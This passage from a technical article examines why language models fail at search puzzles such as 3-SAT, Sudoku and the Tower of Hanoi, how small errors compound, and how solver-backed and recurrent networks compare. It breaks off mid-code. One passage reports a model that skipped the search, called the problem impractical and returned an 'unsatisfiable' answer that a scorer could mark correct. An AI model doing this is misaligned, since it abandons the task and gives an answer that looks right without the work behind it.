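The token budget is also less of an obstacle for moderate-sized 3-SAT formulas than the worst case suggests. If the limit that Pan and colleagues observed for formulas with up to 20 variables also held at 50, their procedure would need at most 6,400 tokens. Although this is an extrapolation, it suggests that the token budget probably wasn't the basic reason GPT-5 struggled with formulas of that size.

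On Sudoku, 50 tokens per node is probably too optimistic. Copying the 81-digit grid after a guess could use all 50 before the model deduces anything. If GPT-6 Astra backtracked as often on Sudoku-Extreme as the solver tdoku, about 22 times per puzzle, its average of 28,000 tokens would work out to nearly 1,300 per backtrack. At that rate, 100,000 tokens would cover fewer than 80 nodes, or about six levels of a full tree. A model that miscopies a value or explores the same branch twice would get even less useful search from the same number of tokens.

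## What goes wrong when a model searches in text?

Reasoning models often write out a search much like a solver's, with guesses, forced values and backtracking. A solver carries out each step exactly, but a model may misread a clause, keep using a value it has undone, try the same dead end twice, or stop before the search is finished. Because every constraint has to hold, one such error can make the model miss the solution.

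### One formula, two failed searches

Hazra and colleagues annotated the written reasoning of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on the same formula, with ten variables and 30 clauses. The formula isn't hard, because three clauses per variable is well below the phase transition, and a random formula of this size has about 19 solutions on average. Both models wrongly concluded that the formula they were given has no solutions.

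GPT-4o took the clauses in order and set whichever variable would make the current clause true. It made $x_{10}$, $x_7$ and $x_3$ true, then $x_4$, $x_6$, $x_5$ and $x_9$ false. Then it came to

$$(\lnot x_{10} \lor x_5 \lor x_4),$$

which these values make false. A solver would now undo a choice. GPT-4o instead reasoned that the variables were already fixed, so no solution could exist. It only had to change its very first choice: with $x_{10}$ false and the other values kept, making $x_1$ and $x_2$ false as well solves the formula. This is greedy search without backtracking, and it succeeds only if the early choices happen to be right.

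R1 searched far more like a solver. It looked for clauses with a single literal, looked for variables that always appear with the same sign, and then counted which variables appear most often. When it reached a contradiction, it worked out which choice was responsible and went back to it. But it also made these mistakes:

- It took $(\lnot x_6 \lor \lnot x_9 \lor x_3)$ to force $x_3$ to be true, although $x_9$ was false and the clause already held.
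- After backtracking past the choice that had led to this value, it went on treating $x_3$ as true and used it to deduce that $x_2$ is false.
- With $x_{10}$, $x_5$ and $x_4$ all false, it took the clause that had defeated GPT-4o to require $x_5$ to be true. The clause already held because $x_{10}$ was false.

The first two mistakes were harmless because, when $x_7$ is true, two other clauses force $x_2$ to be false whatever the value of $x_3$. The third was fatal because it made R1 reject a branch that contains solutions. One such solution makes $x_7$ true and the other nine variables false.

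R1 then tried making $x_{10}$ true, which opens up the other half of all possible assignments. It stopped before finishing that half, on the grounds that every path it had tried led to a contradiction. That would prove the formula unsatisfiable only if no untried choices remained.

The stale value of $x_3$ is a typical hazard of searching in text. A language model can't erase an old value the way a solver does, so it has to work out each time whether the value still applies.

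R1 also sometimes left out a clause, for example by considering only 47 of 48. It could then accept an assignment that violates the missing clause, whereas misreading a clause can add a false constraint that rules out real solutions.

The ordinary models sometimes didn't search at all, while R1 attempted every problem. Given a formula with 49 clauses, one ordinary model described what a SAT solver would do, called the problem impractical to solve by hand, and returned the empty answer that stands for "unsatisfiable". An automatic scorer would have marked that answer correct on a formula without solutions.

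Hazra and colleagues picked these traces as illustrations and did not count how often each error occurred. The traces are good evidence that the errors happen, but they don't show which error causes the most wrong answers.

### Repeated and missing branches

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, found similar errors in other tasks. They asked six reasoning models, including o3, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write their steps in a fixed format so that a program could compare each trace with a correct one. They define a systematic search as one that makes only legal moves, reaches a solution and takes no unnecessary steps, and they argue that the models wander instead.

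One task was the 24 game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 12, 13, 2 and 8, one answer is $8 \times (2 + 13 - 12)$. In one trace, the model tried $12 + 13 - 8 + 2 = 19$ at least three times before it found the answer. In another, the model alternated between two unsuccessful ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

Such loops can be worse when no solution exists, because a search that never rules anything out for good has no natural point at which to stop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of self-reinforcing loops in reasoning models, includes a trace on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. In the ordinary puzzle, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without a larger disk resting on a smaller one. This version had 18 disks and prescribed how many moves each had to make, starting with one each for disks 1 and 2. That is impossible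 because the smaller of the two needs at least two moves, one to get out of the way and another to go back on top.

R1 had a milder form of this problem on 3-SAT. Its output stayed long even on formulas with so many clauses that a contradiction should appear quickly. One complete search is enough to show that a formula has no solution, but Hazra and colleagues explain that when R1 reached a contradiction with one strategy, it often started over with another to make sure.

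Skipping a branch is worse than repeating one, because the model can miss the solution rather than just waste tokens. Lu and colleagues asked the models to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. Both the strongest and weakest models found a smaller share of the orderings as the total number grew.

A simple formula describes the effect. Suppose a solution lies $d$ two-way choices deep, and at each choice after the first the model keeps the branch leading to it with probability $q$. If there are $m$ solutions, the chance of finding at least one is

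$$1 - (1 - q^{\,d-1})^m.$$

For a model that keeps the right branch 95% of the time, this gives:

| Depth of the search | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 choices | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 20 choices | 38% | 99% |
| 50 choices | 8% | 57% |

A careless search can therefore look almost perfect on problems with many solutions. The probability formula overstates the chance of success, because it treats the ten solutions as if the model missed each one independently. Real solutions often share their early choices, so one omission can lose several at once. Still, the formula fits the finding that ordinary models did better on problems with more satisfying assignments. On unsatisfiable problems, a model that skips half the branches still gives the right verdict, because there is no solution to miss.

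### How small errors compound

Even a model that rarely slips will probably slip somewhere in a long enough search. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes $t$ steps without an error with probability $p^t$. At 99.9% accuracy per step,

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

so it gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Over 10,000 steps the figure is 0.005%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this kind of argument in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

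*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that, by the same formula, small gains in per-step accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. A model with per-step accuracy $p$ can complete about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps with a success rate of $s$. For a 50% success rate, that is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 steps at 99.99%, a tenfold increase from an improvement too small to notice in a test of single steps.

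In practice, errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and told them at every turn which word's number to add to a running total, so the models had nothing to plan. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but when it answered without written reasoning, fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns.

The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even for very large models. One explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the same way it has gone so far, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

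Reasoning models resisted this effect. With written reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This result may not fully apply to a long SAT search, because faulty reasoning stays in the text during a single search. In the experiment, the model received its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, so it calculated afresh each turn.

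The formula $p^t$ also gets the shape of the decline wrong, according to Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text until they tip the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy on a task of length $c$ has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of plausible wrong directions $q$. For $q = 2$ it reduces to

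$$1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

Suppose this curve and the independent-error curve both give 63% at 100 steps:

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster. A gradual build-up of noise can therefore cause a sudden collapse, even if the model never stops understanding the task. The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and three models, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention noise is the cause.

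### How often do models repair their errors?

The other assumption, that models never correct themselves, is clearly false for reasoning models. R1 repeatedly found contradictions and revised earlier choices. If a model makes an average of one error per 1,000 steps, repairing 90% of its errors raises its chance of completing 1,000 steps with no unrepaired error from 37% to about 90%.

None of these studies measured the share of errors that models repair, but there is indirect evidence. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) extracted each complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while reasoning about the Tower of Hanoi. With up to four disks, the model tended to find the answer early and then consider wrong ones. With five to seven, later attempts were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones, so the model was repairing some of its mistakes.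 With eight or more, almost no attempt was correct, and on hard puzzles the model often stuck to an early wrong solution.

Long error-free runs also put an upper limit on the rate of errors left after any repairs. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single answer and still get at least 80% of the totals right. The counts were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5 makes one unrepaired error in about 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro makes one in about 540. Adding numbers involves no guessing or backtracking, so error rates in a real search are probably higher.

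A longer trace doesn't necessarily contain more search. Berdoz and colleagues turned open models' reasoning on grid puzzles into graphs, with a node for each claim and an arrow for each inference, and used a program to check the claims against the puzzle. Qwen 3 235B solved the same Tents puzzle twice, once fairly directly and once with many side branches. Across all traces, the more focused ones had fewer false claims, and their first error came later. Length wasn't significantly related to focus, and the extra tokens in long traces were mostly used for checking. These are correlations, so we can't tell from them whether a more focused search would prevent errors or whether errors make a search less focused.

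### Why wording and format matter

A language model has to work out the constraints from the text before it can search, and how it searches depends on that text. A solver, by contrast, gives the same answer whether the variables stand for foods or for gates in a circuit, because the words are not part of its input.

Hazra and colleagues saw this in R1's traces. When the formula was a list of signed integers, R1 built an orderly search tree. On the equivalent menu puzzles, its search was much less structured, with more local changes to a complete order, and in one case it accepted an order when no order could satisfy everyone. The other models mostly used trial and error on menus, typically counting how many diners liked each dish and ordering the popular ones. On raw clauses they more often set out to backtrack, but they didn't always do it, as GPT-4o's failed search shows.

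There are at least two plausible reasons. First, the model has to turn each "likes" or "dislikes" into a literal with the right sign, and a formula with 43 clauses contains 129 literals. At 99.9% accuracy per literal, it would translate the whole menu correctly only 88% of the time, before any search begins. Second, the everyday meaning of the words is misleading. Someone who dislikes pie would normally object to an order with pie in it, but in the puzzle that diner is satisfied as long as one of the other two conditions holds.

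A model can search in a less orderly way without scoring lower. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was similar in the two formats, perhaps because it searched badly in both. In the SATQuest tests, R1 lost accuracy when the same formulas appeared in a different notation, which suggests that format matters more for models that have a search method a change of format can disrupt.

The notation a model uses in its working also affects its accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, such as $x^3$ for the thousands. With these labels, the model did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels probably make it easier to pick out the right digit among many similar ones. A long list of clauses over the same ten variables poses a similar difficulty, though nobody in these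 studies tried labels on SAT.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The best-known dispute about these failures began in June 2025, when Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- The Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks.
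- Checker Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping. It takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

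Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiments' design had caused much of the collapse. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so a 15-disk solution needs about 330,000, far above the limit of 64,000. In someone else's replication, a model stopped partway through and wrote that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long". River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the original paper had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles.

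The River Crossing objection is correct, and Apple's later version omits those puzzles, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The output limit explains much less. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before they reached the limit. Lawsen's remaining explanation is that these models cut their answers short before they had to. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. An answer that was only cut short would contain no wrong moves.

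They also ruled out random token sampling as the main cause. R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always picked the most probable token, and random sampling raised its accuracy there to 18%. Compounding errors could still be a cause, because a model can make the same small mistakes without any randomness.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, although he ran too few trials for a firm figure. The models had therefore learned the method, or at least memorized the standard program for a famous puzzle. The original test also required them to carry out all 32,767 moves themselves, which is a different ability from writing down the method.

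Raju and Netrapalli tested the second ability separately. They asked models for only the first $c$ moves of the ten-disk puzzle, shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would be useless, and supplied a rule that gives the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as $c$ grew, in line with their formula for accumulating errors. This is strong evidence that much of the Hanoi collapse comes from failing to carry out a known method.

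*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reached a different conclusion after testing Gemini 2.5 Pro on only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks, which the paper took as a sign that the difficulty lies in the puzzle's structure, not in the length of the output. But even when it gives a few moves at a time, the model has to make 255 correct moves in total, and at 99% accuracy per move it would succeed only 8% of the time. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress, much like the loops in the 24 game.

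Compounding errors are a poor explanation for the failures in Checker Jumping. Models collapsed at four pieces per side, which takes 24 moves, and having the method in the prompt made no real difference. Failing at least 95% of the time over 24 moves implies an accuracy below about 88% per move, yet the same models could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Either they did not follow the method they were given, or they kept losing track of the board. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same two puzzles with the method supplied and asks for the new position after every move, so a badly chosen move can be distinguished from a correct move that the model carried out wrongly.

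River Crossing comes closest to the difficulty of 3-SAT. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable puzzles and found that it could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That takes about 200 crossings but hardly any search, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time while everyone stays with their own agent. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which is the largest solvable case for that boat and has very few safe sequences. As with tightly constrained formulas, a short problem with few solutions was harder than a long one with an obvious pattern.

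The same test also weakens one of Apple's replies. Shojaee and colleagues defended their River Crossing result by noting that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of that size, so the failure does not apply to reasoning models in general.

The objections leave a narrower claim, that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures, even ones they knew or were given, and often failed at short puzzles that required real search. The evidence for a fundamental barrier is weak, because the point of collapse differs so much between models and puzzles. Utsho and colleagues still describe a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi in their April 2026 study, which included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models solved between 44% and 68% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in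 October 2026, which suggests that they can sustain a much longer search than the models in Apple's paper.

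## Can a neural network learn to solve these puzzles without a solver?

Neural networks can learn to solve at least Sudoku without a solver. A network with 800,000 parameters can solve more than 99.9% of Sudoku-Extreme after training on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, so the difficulty isn't inherent to neural networks. The networks that do this well work on the whole grid at once instead of writing out an answer token by token, and the best ones also search.

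### Filling the cells in a useful order

A small language model can learn ordinary Sudoku if its training data present the cells in a helpful order. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained a model with 42 million parameters and eight layers on 1.8 million puzzles. For each empty cell it wrote three tokens: the row, the column and the digit. The researchers compared three ways of ordering the cells in the training solutions:

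| Order of the cells | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Row by row from the top left | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| The order in which a solver fills them | 94.2% | 87.2% |

The solver uses seven common human strategies and tries the easier ones first. Suppose the top-left cell can be deduced only after ten other cells are filled. If the model goes row by row, it has to work out all ten in a single pass through its layers, because it writes the top-left cell first. In the solver's order, it writes those ten first, and the top-left cell then takes only a short deduction. The answer has the same number of tokens either way, so the gain comes from the digits the model has already written when it fills each cell.

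This training also teaches the model to find a cell it can fill, which was harder than choosing the digit. When the solver named the next cell and the model only had to supply the digit, the share of correct cells rose from 94.2% to 99.0%. The same hints hardly helped the model trained in random order, which reached only 54.6%. Shah and colleagues suggest that this model had to practice so many hard cells during training that it never properly learned the easy deductions.

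Mistakes were concentrated in a few puzzles. If each cell had an independent 94.2% chance of being right, the model would complete a puzzle with 50 empty cells only about 5% of the time, yet it solved 87%. In the puzzles it failed, nearly half the cells must have been wrong. One wrong digit made later ones more likely, and the model couldn't go back to correct it. Keeping the five most probable partial answers at each step, a method called beam search, raised the share of solved puzzles to 94.2%.

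These puzzles are much easier than Sudoku-Extreme because the researchers removed every puzzle that the seven strategies couldn't solve. The model therefore never needed to guess. It also depended on a solver to write its training sequences, though a network may be able to find a good order itself. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) describes a 5.3-million-parameter network that was trained on about 570,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and can fill cells in any order. This network got more cells right when it started with the cell it was most confident about than when it followed the solver-derived orders the researchers tried.

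### Networks that revise the whole grid

Another approach is to use a recurrent network, which runs the same layers repeatedly and feeds the results back in. This lets it do a lot of sequential computation with few parameters. Unlike a language model, it can also replace any digit in its draft solution.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. In the 2025 paper that introduced both HRM and the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark, the model solved 55% of the benchmark after training on 1,000 puzzles. Counts of training puzzles are slightly misleading, because researchers usually add altered copies with the digits renamed or the grid rearranged. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), for example, adds 1,000 copies of each of its 1,000 puzzles.

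The two-module hierarchy probably doesn't matter much. *Less is More* (2025) cites an analysis on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles in which HRM's inner loop raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0%. Most of the benefit came from improving the answer over several rounds. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has no hierarchy and only two layers, solved 87% of Sudoku-Extreme.

TRM keeps a draft of the answer and a separate set of numbers called the context. It updates the context six times using the puzzle, the draft and the old context, then updates the draft once. As *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles* explains, the context lets the network store anything that helps, such as a record of its recent changes. The network goes through this cycle three times in each of 16 rounds. That makes

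$$2 \times (6 + 1) \times 3 \times 16 = 672$$

layers' worth of computation, one after another, from a network with two layers.

In its final step, TRM picks the most probable digit for each cell separately, so nothing ensures that the digits are consistent. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tested one version on 1,000 puzzles. It failed on 469, each time returning a full grid that broke the rules. The researchers then kept the network's four most probable digits for each cell and ran a backtracking search over them, which solved 223 of the 469. Some of this improvement is due to the search itself, since backtracking can solve Sudoku without a network. But the correct digits were often among the network's top choices, and the network had no way to assemble a consistent set.

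### The Lattice Deduction Transformer

The Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT) adds that missing search. It keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, much as a classical Sudoku solver does, but a network decides which of them to remove. ("Lattice" is the mathematical name for the set of all such lists, ordered by how much they rule out.) *Lattice Deduction Transformers* describes the loop:

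1. **Evaluate.** The network reads the remaining candidates and gives each a probability of still being possible. It also estimates the probability that the grid contains a contradiction.
2. **Eliminate.** The program removes every candidate with a probability below about 10%.
3. **Detect conflict.** If the estimated probability of a contradiction is above 60%, or a cell has no candidates left, the program drops this attempt and restarts from the original puzzle.
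4. **Stop.** If every cell has exactly one candidate, the program returns the grid.
5. **Branch.** Otherwise it picks a random unsettled cell, gives it the digit the network rates highest, and goes back to the first step.

The program runs 64 attempts at each puzzle in parallel and stops when one of them produces a grid. Between steps it passes on only the lists of candidates and discards the network's internal state.

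The researchers train the network on partly solved grids that it has produced itself, comparing its output with the known solution. The network should keep a candidate digit only if the solution uses it. The penalty for removing a correct digit is eight times that for keeping a wrong one, because an attempt can't recover a removed digit, while an extra candidate only lengthens the search. In versions trained for half as long, equal penalties cut accuracy from 99.9% to 26%. The researchers also train the network on grids with deliberately wrong digits so that it learns to recognize contradictions.

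After 4,000 training steps, which take 13 minutes on one Nvidia B200 chip, the LDT did far better than released versions of the two earlier models:

| Model | Parameters | Solved | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| TRM | 5 million | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| LDT, up to 1,000 rounds | 0.8 million | 99.988% | 0.0003% |

The TRM in this comparison is a public reproduction, which may be why it falls short of the original 87%. The LDT figures come from three separately trained copies, each tested on all 422,786 puzzles. Together they gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. In every other failure, the program reached its round limit and gave no answer. With a limit of 10,000 rounds, it solved 99.999% of the puzzles.

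Wrong answers are so rare because the network can detect contradictions. When the researchers removed the contradiction output, the program returned a wrong grid for 300 of 409 puzzles and never ran out of rounds. Without the altered copies used in training, the LDT still solved 96.5% of the puzzles, but it got all the others wrong instead of giving no answer.

The program relies heavily on search, and with a limit of one round it left 75% of the puzzles unsolved. Its search differs from a classical solver's because it starts over after a conflict. Undoing only the latest guess instead lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 79.5% in the half-trained versions, partly because the program could make the same guess again. Forbidding that guess brought accuracy back up to 99.0%. Starting over also helps because it undoes any wrong eliminations the network made earlier in the attempt.

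Guessing in the cell with the fewest candidates saves a classical solver work, but here it lowered accuracy to 96.0%. A likely reason is that it makes the 64 attempts too similar. When the program also chose the digit at random, weighted by the network's ratings, accuracy with the same rule rose to 99.7%.

The LDT needs no outside solver, but it is itself a solver that combines a hand-written search loop with learned deductions. It is also slow for a solver, taking about 42 milliseconds of processor time per puzzle on a data-center chip, roughly a thousand times as long as Tdoku takes for a very hard puzzle on a laptop.

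The tests also help separate the effect of repeating layers from the effect of sequential computation in general. A version with 16 different layers, none repeated, solved 99.7% with the same training computation, though it needed four times as many parameters and gave more wrong answers. An ordinary deep transformer can therefore learn these deductions well. The small language model from the same paper, which solved no natural puzzles, had to write its digits in a fixed order and had no search to correct them.

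### Learning the rules from solved grids

CRAM, a newer network that the British company Prefrontal presented in November 2026, matches these results with a method based on ideas from the 1980s. According to a Russian news report, *Нейросеть из прошлого уничтожила судоку. Современному ИИ стало немного неловко* (Antipov, 2026), CRAM solved 99.996% of 412,786 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles after 42 milliseconds of training. It never returned a wrong grid, though it sometimes ran out of attempts.

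CRAM learns to assign a number, called the energy, to every possible way of filling the grid. Combinations that never occur in solved puzzles raise the energy. To solve a new puzzle, the program keeps the clues fixed, fills the other cells at random and changes them to lower the energy. It runs four searches and stops when one reaches a set threshold. This is local search with a learned count of broken rules, and it automatically spends more time on harder puzzles. The median amount of computation was 22 times as high for the hardest group as for the easiest.

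Nobody told CRAM about rows, columns or blocks. After training, it penalized equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells where Sudoku forbids them. This is easier than it sounds. A completed grid contains $9 \times 36 = 324$ pairs of equal digits, and all of them are among the 2,430 pairs of cells that may match. On average, a permitted pair therefore matches in

$$324 / 2{,}430 \approx 13\%$$

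of solved grids. After 100 random solutions, the expected number of permitted pairs that have never matched is only about 0.01, so nearly every pair that hasn't matched is a forbidden one.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) learns the rules by this kind of counting. From 1,000 solutions it recovers exactly 7,290 prohibitions, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 810 pairs. Its network then solves the puzzle by steadily raising the penalty on any rule that stays broken, which pushes it out of dead ends. It solved all 1,000 puzzles in a sample from Sudoku-Extreme, in a median of 104 milliseconds on one processor core. Without the growing penalties it solved none, although it had learned the same rules, so most of the difficulty is in the search.

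The 42-millisecond training time is therefore due as much to Sudoku as to CRAM. The comparison also somewhat favors CRAM, because its timing began after the software had loaded, while the competing models were timed from a cold start. When the researchers wrote the rules in by hand, CRAM solved every test puzzle. Antipov concludes that high accuracy on such tests doesn't prove a capacity for complex reasoning, and reports that the researchers themselves warn against applying the results to programming or mathematical proofs.

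### When the puzzles change

A network can do very well on puzzles like those it trained on but fail on slightly different ones. Kong and colleagues stress the example of SATNet, a 2019 network with a built-in layer that solves an approximate, continuous version of SAT. It solved 98.3% of Sudokus with 31 to 42 clues, the range used in training, but 3.2% of those with 17 to 34 clues. Both tests used the same rules, so SATNet had learned something that worked for puzzles with more clues, not the rules of Sudoku.

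Later networks do better on the puzzles with fewer clues. AKOrN solved 89.5% of them, but it made 4,096 attempts at each one and took a vote. Kong and colleagues argue that a user could not tell from even a much higher accuracy whether a particular answer is right, because accuracy is an average over many puzzles. They say a purely neural system would refute their position if it broke the rules on fewer than 1% of puzzles from a changed distribution, on a benchmark fixed in advance, without a solver, a checker or built-in constraints.

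The LDT's results on Snowflake Sudoku, the puzzles made of hexagons, come close to that standard in one test and miss it badly in another. When researchers trained it on puzzles with six to eight hexagons, it solved 99.4% of those with nine or ten and gave wrong answers on 0.2%. When they trained it on four to six hexagons, it solved 77.2% of the larger puzzles and got 15.8% wrong. The errors grew with the distance from the training sizes:

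| Hexagons in the test puzzle | Solved | Wrong grid | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1% |

The successful test doesn't refute Kong and colleagues' argument, because nobody fixed the benchmark in advance, the network received a list of which cells belong to the same group, and the search loop is hand-written. The second test supports their argument quite strongly. On Sudoku-Extreme, the program nearly always detected its own failures, but this depends on how well the network recognizes contradictions, which it does less reliably on unfamiliar puzzles, and more search doesn't help if the network accepts an incorrect grid.

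Search still made the system much more robust. When the same network was trained to predict the whole solution at once, it solved only 3.3% of the ten-hexagon puzzles.

Even on familiar problems, the LDT doesn't always fail safely. A larger version trained on one solution per maze solved 99.0% of the Maze-Hard mazes, but 27 of its 30 failures over three training runs were wrong answers. Nearly all were paths slightly longer than the shortest one. Whether a path is the shortest depends on the entire maze, whereas a repeated digit in a Sudoku shows up within one row, column or block.

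A simple remedy for Sudoku is to add a checker, which would reject every wrong grid. With a checker, the LDT would have returned no wrong Snowflake grids even in the worst test, but it would not have solved any more of the puzzles.

### New rules

Each of these networks handles one family of puzzles. The LDT needed separate training for Sudoku, Snowflake Sudoku and mazes. It did poorly on ARC-AGI, where every task has its own rules and the solver must infer them from a few examples. Its accuracy levelled off at about 36%, and search did not help because the network could no longer distinguish good branches from bad ones.

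Some networks are more flexible. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, de Felice (2026) built the connections between variables and constraints into the network. It solves 99% of Sudoku-Extreme with only 16,000 parameters. It also works on larger mazes and N-Queens boards than it saw in training, and has the best results of any neural method on Boolean satisfiability. The network in *The Lagrangian Brain* can combine rules. It learned the standard Sudoku rules from one set of examples, and the extra rule that each diagonal must contain nine different digits from another. It then solved all 200 puzzles that required both.

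But these networks still get their rules as solved examples or as a formal list of connections. None of them can read a sentence such as "equal digits can't be a knight's move apart" and apply it, whereas near-perfect results on Snowflake Sudoku in October 2026 show that language models can.

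## What changes when the model translates the problem for a solver?

When a language model translates a puzzle for a solver, the model writes down the variables and constraints, and the solver searches for values that satisfy them. The solver's search is reliable, so most of the remaining errors come from the translation. On a varied set of 164 problems, the best single attempts gave a correct result 75% of the time. Models do better when they can run their programs and revise them, but a program can run without errors and still describe the wrong problem.

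### From a menu to clauses

Jay, one of the diners in a menu puzzle, likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie. An order suits Jay if it includes either of the two dishes or leaves out the pie, which gives the clause (nachos ∨ ratatouille ∨ ¬pie). The whole puzzle has six diners:

| Diner | Likes | Dislikes | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay | nachos, ratatouille | pie | nachos ∨ ratatouille ∨ ¬pie |
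| Ada | pie | burger, ravioli | pie ∨ ¬burger ∨ ¬ravioli |
| Zoe | ravioli | pie, burger | ravioli ∨ ¬pie ∨ ¬burger |
| Arun | ratatouille | pie, nachos | ratatouille ∨ ¬pie ∨ ¬nachos |
| Ula | ratatouille | ravioli, nachos | ratatouille ∨ ¬ravioli ∨ ¬nachos |
| Ying | nachos, ratatouille | burger | nachos ∨ ratatouille ∨ ¬burger |

Ordering ratatouille satisfies four of the diners, and leaving out burgers satisfies Ada and Zoe. The solver has to find that combination. The model only translates each row separately, so it never guesses or backtracks, and its work grows in proportion to the number of diners.

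*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an ordinary model from 2023, both on its own and as a translator for a SAT solver, using formulas with up to ten variables. When the model had to find the solution itself, its accuracy fell to about 10% near the phase transition. When it translated problems worded as menu choices into clauses for the solver, accuracy was close to 100% at every ratio of clauses to variables. Other models of the time also improved with the solver.

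This result makes it unlikely that misread preferences were the main reason GPT-4 Turbo failed on menus. But the translation was unusually easy. Hazra and colleagues point out in the 2025 version of the study that every menu follows a fixed template, so a simple conventional program could translate it too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that search was the weak point, but it shows little about how well a model formalizes an ordinary description.

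The hope of automating that step is older than language models. In the 1990s Eugene Freuder described the "Holy Grail" of programming as "the user states the problem, the computer solves it". *Holy Grail 2.0* (Tsouros, Verhaeghe and colleagues, 2023) proposed that language models could automate the step by extracting the constraints from a description. Two systems from the same year, SatLM and Logic-LM, applied the idea to reasoning questions. In SatLM, a model turns the text into logical formulas and a SAT solver works out the answer. Logic-LM also sends the solver's error messages back to the model so that it can correct its formulas.

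Later models still fail often enough when solving problems directly to justify using a solver. *ConstraintBench* (2026) gave six leading models 200 planning and allocation tasks to solve directly. The best model's answers obeyed all the constraints in 65.0% of tasks, and no model's answers were both valid and optimal in more than 30.5%. The commercial solver Gurobi verified the reference solutions.

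### A Sudoku program and its possible errors

MiniZinc is a language for describing constraint problems in a form that many different solvers can use. A complete Sudoku program is short:

```
include "globals.mzn";
array[1..9, 1..9] of 0..9: clue;      % 0 = empty cell
array[1..9, 1..9] of var 1..9: x;

constraint forall(r, c in 1..9 where clue[r,c] > 0)
  (x[r,c] = clue[r,c]);
constraint forall(r in 1..9)          % rows
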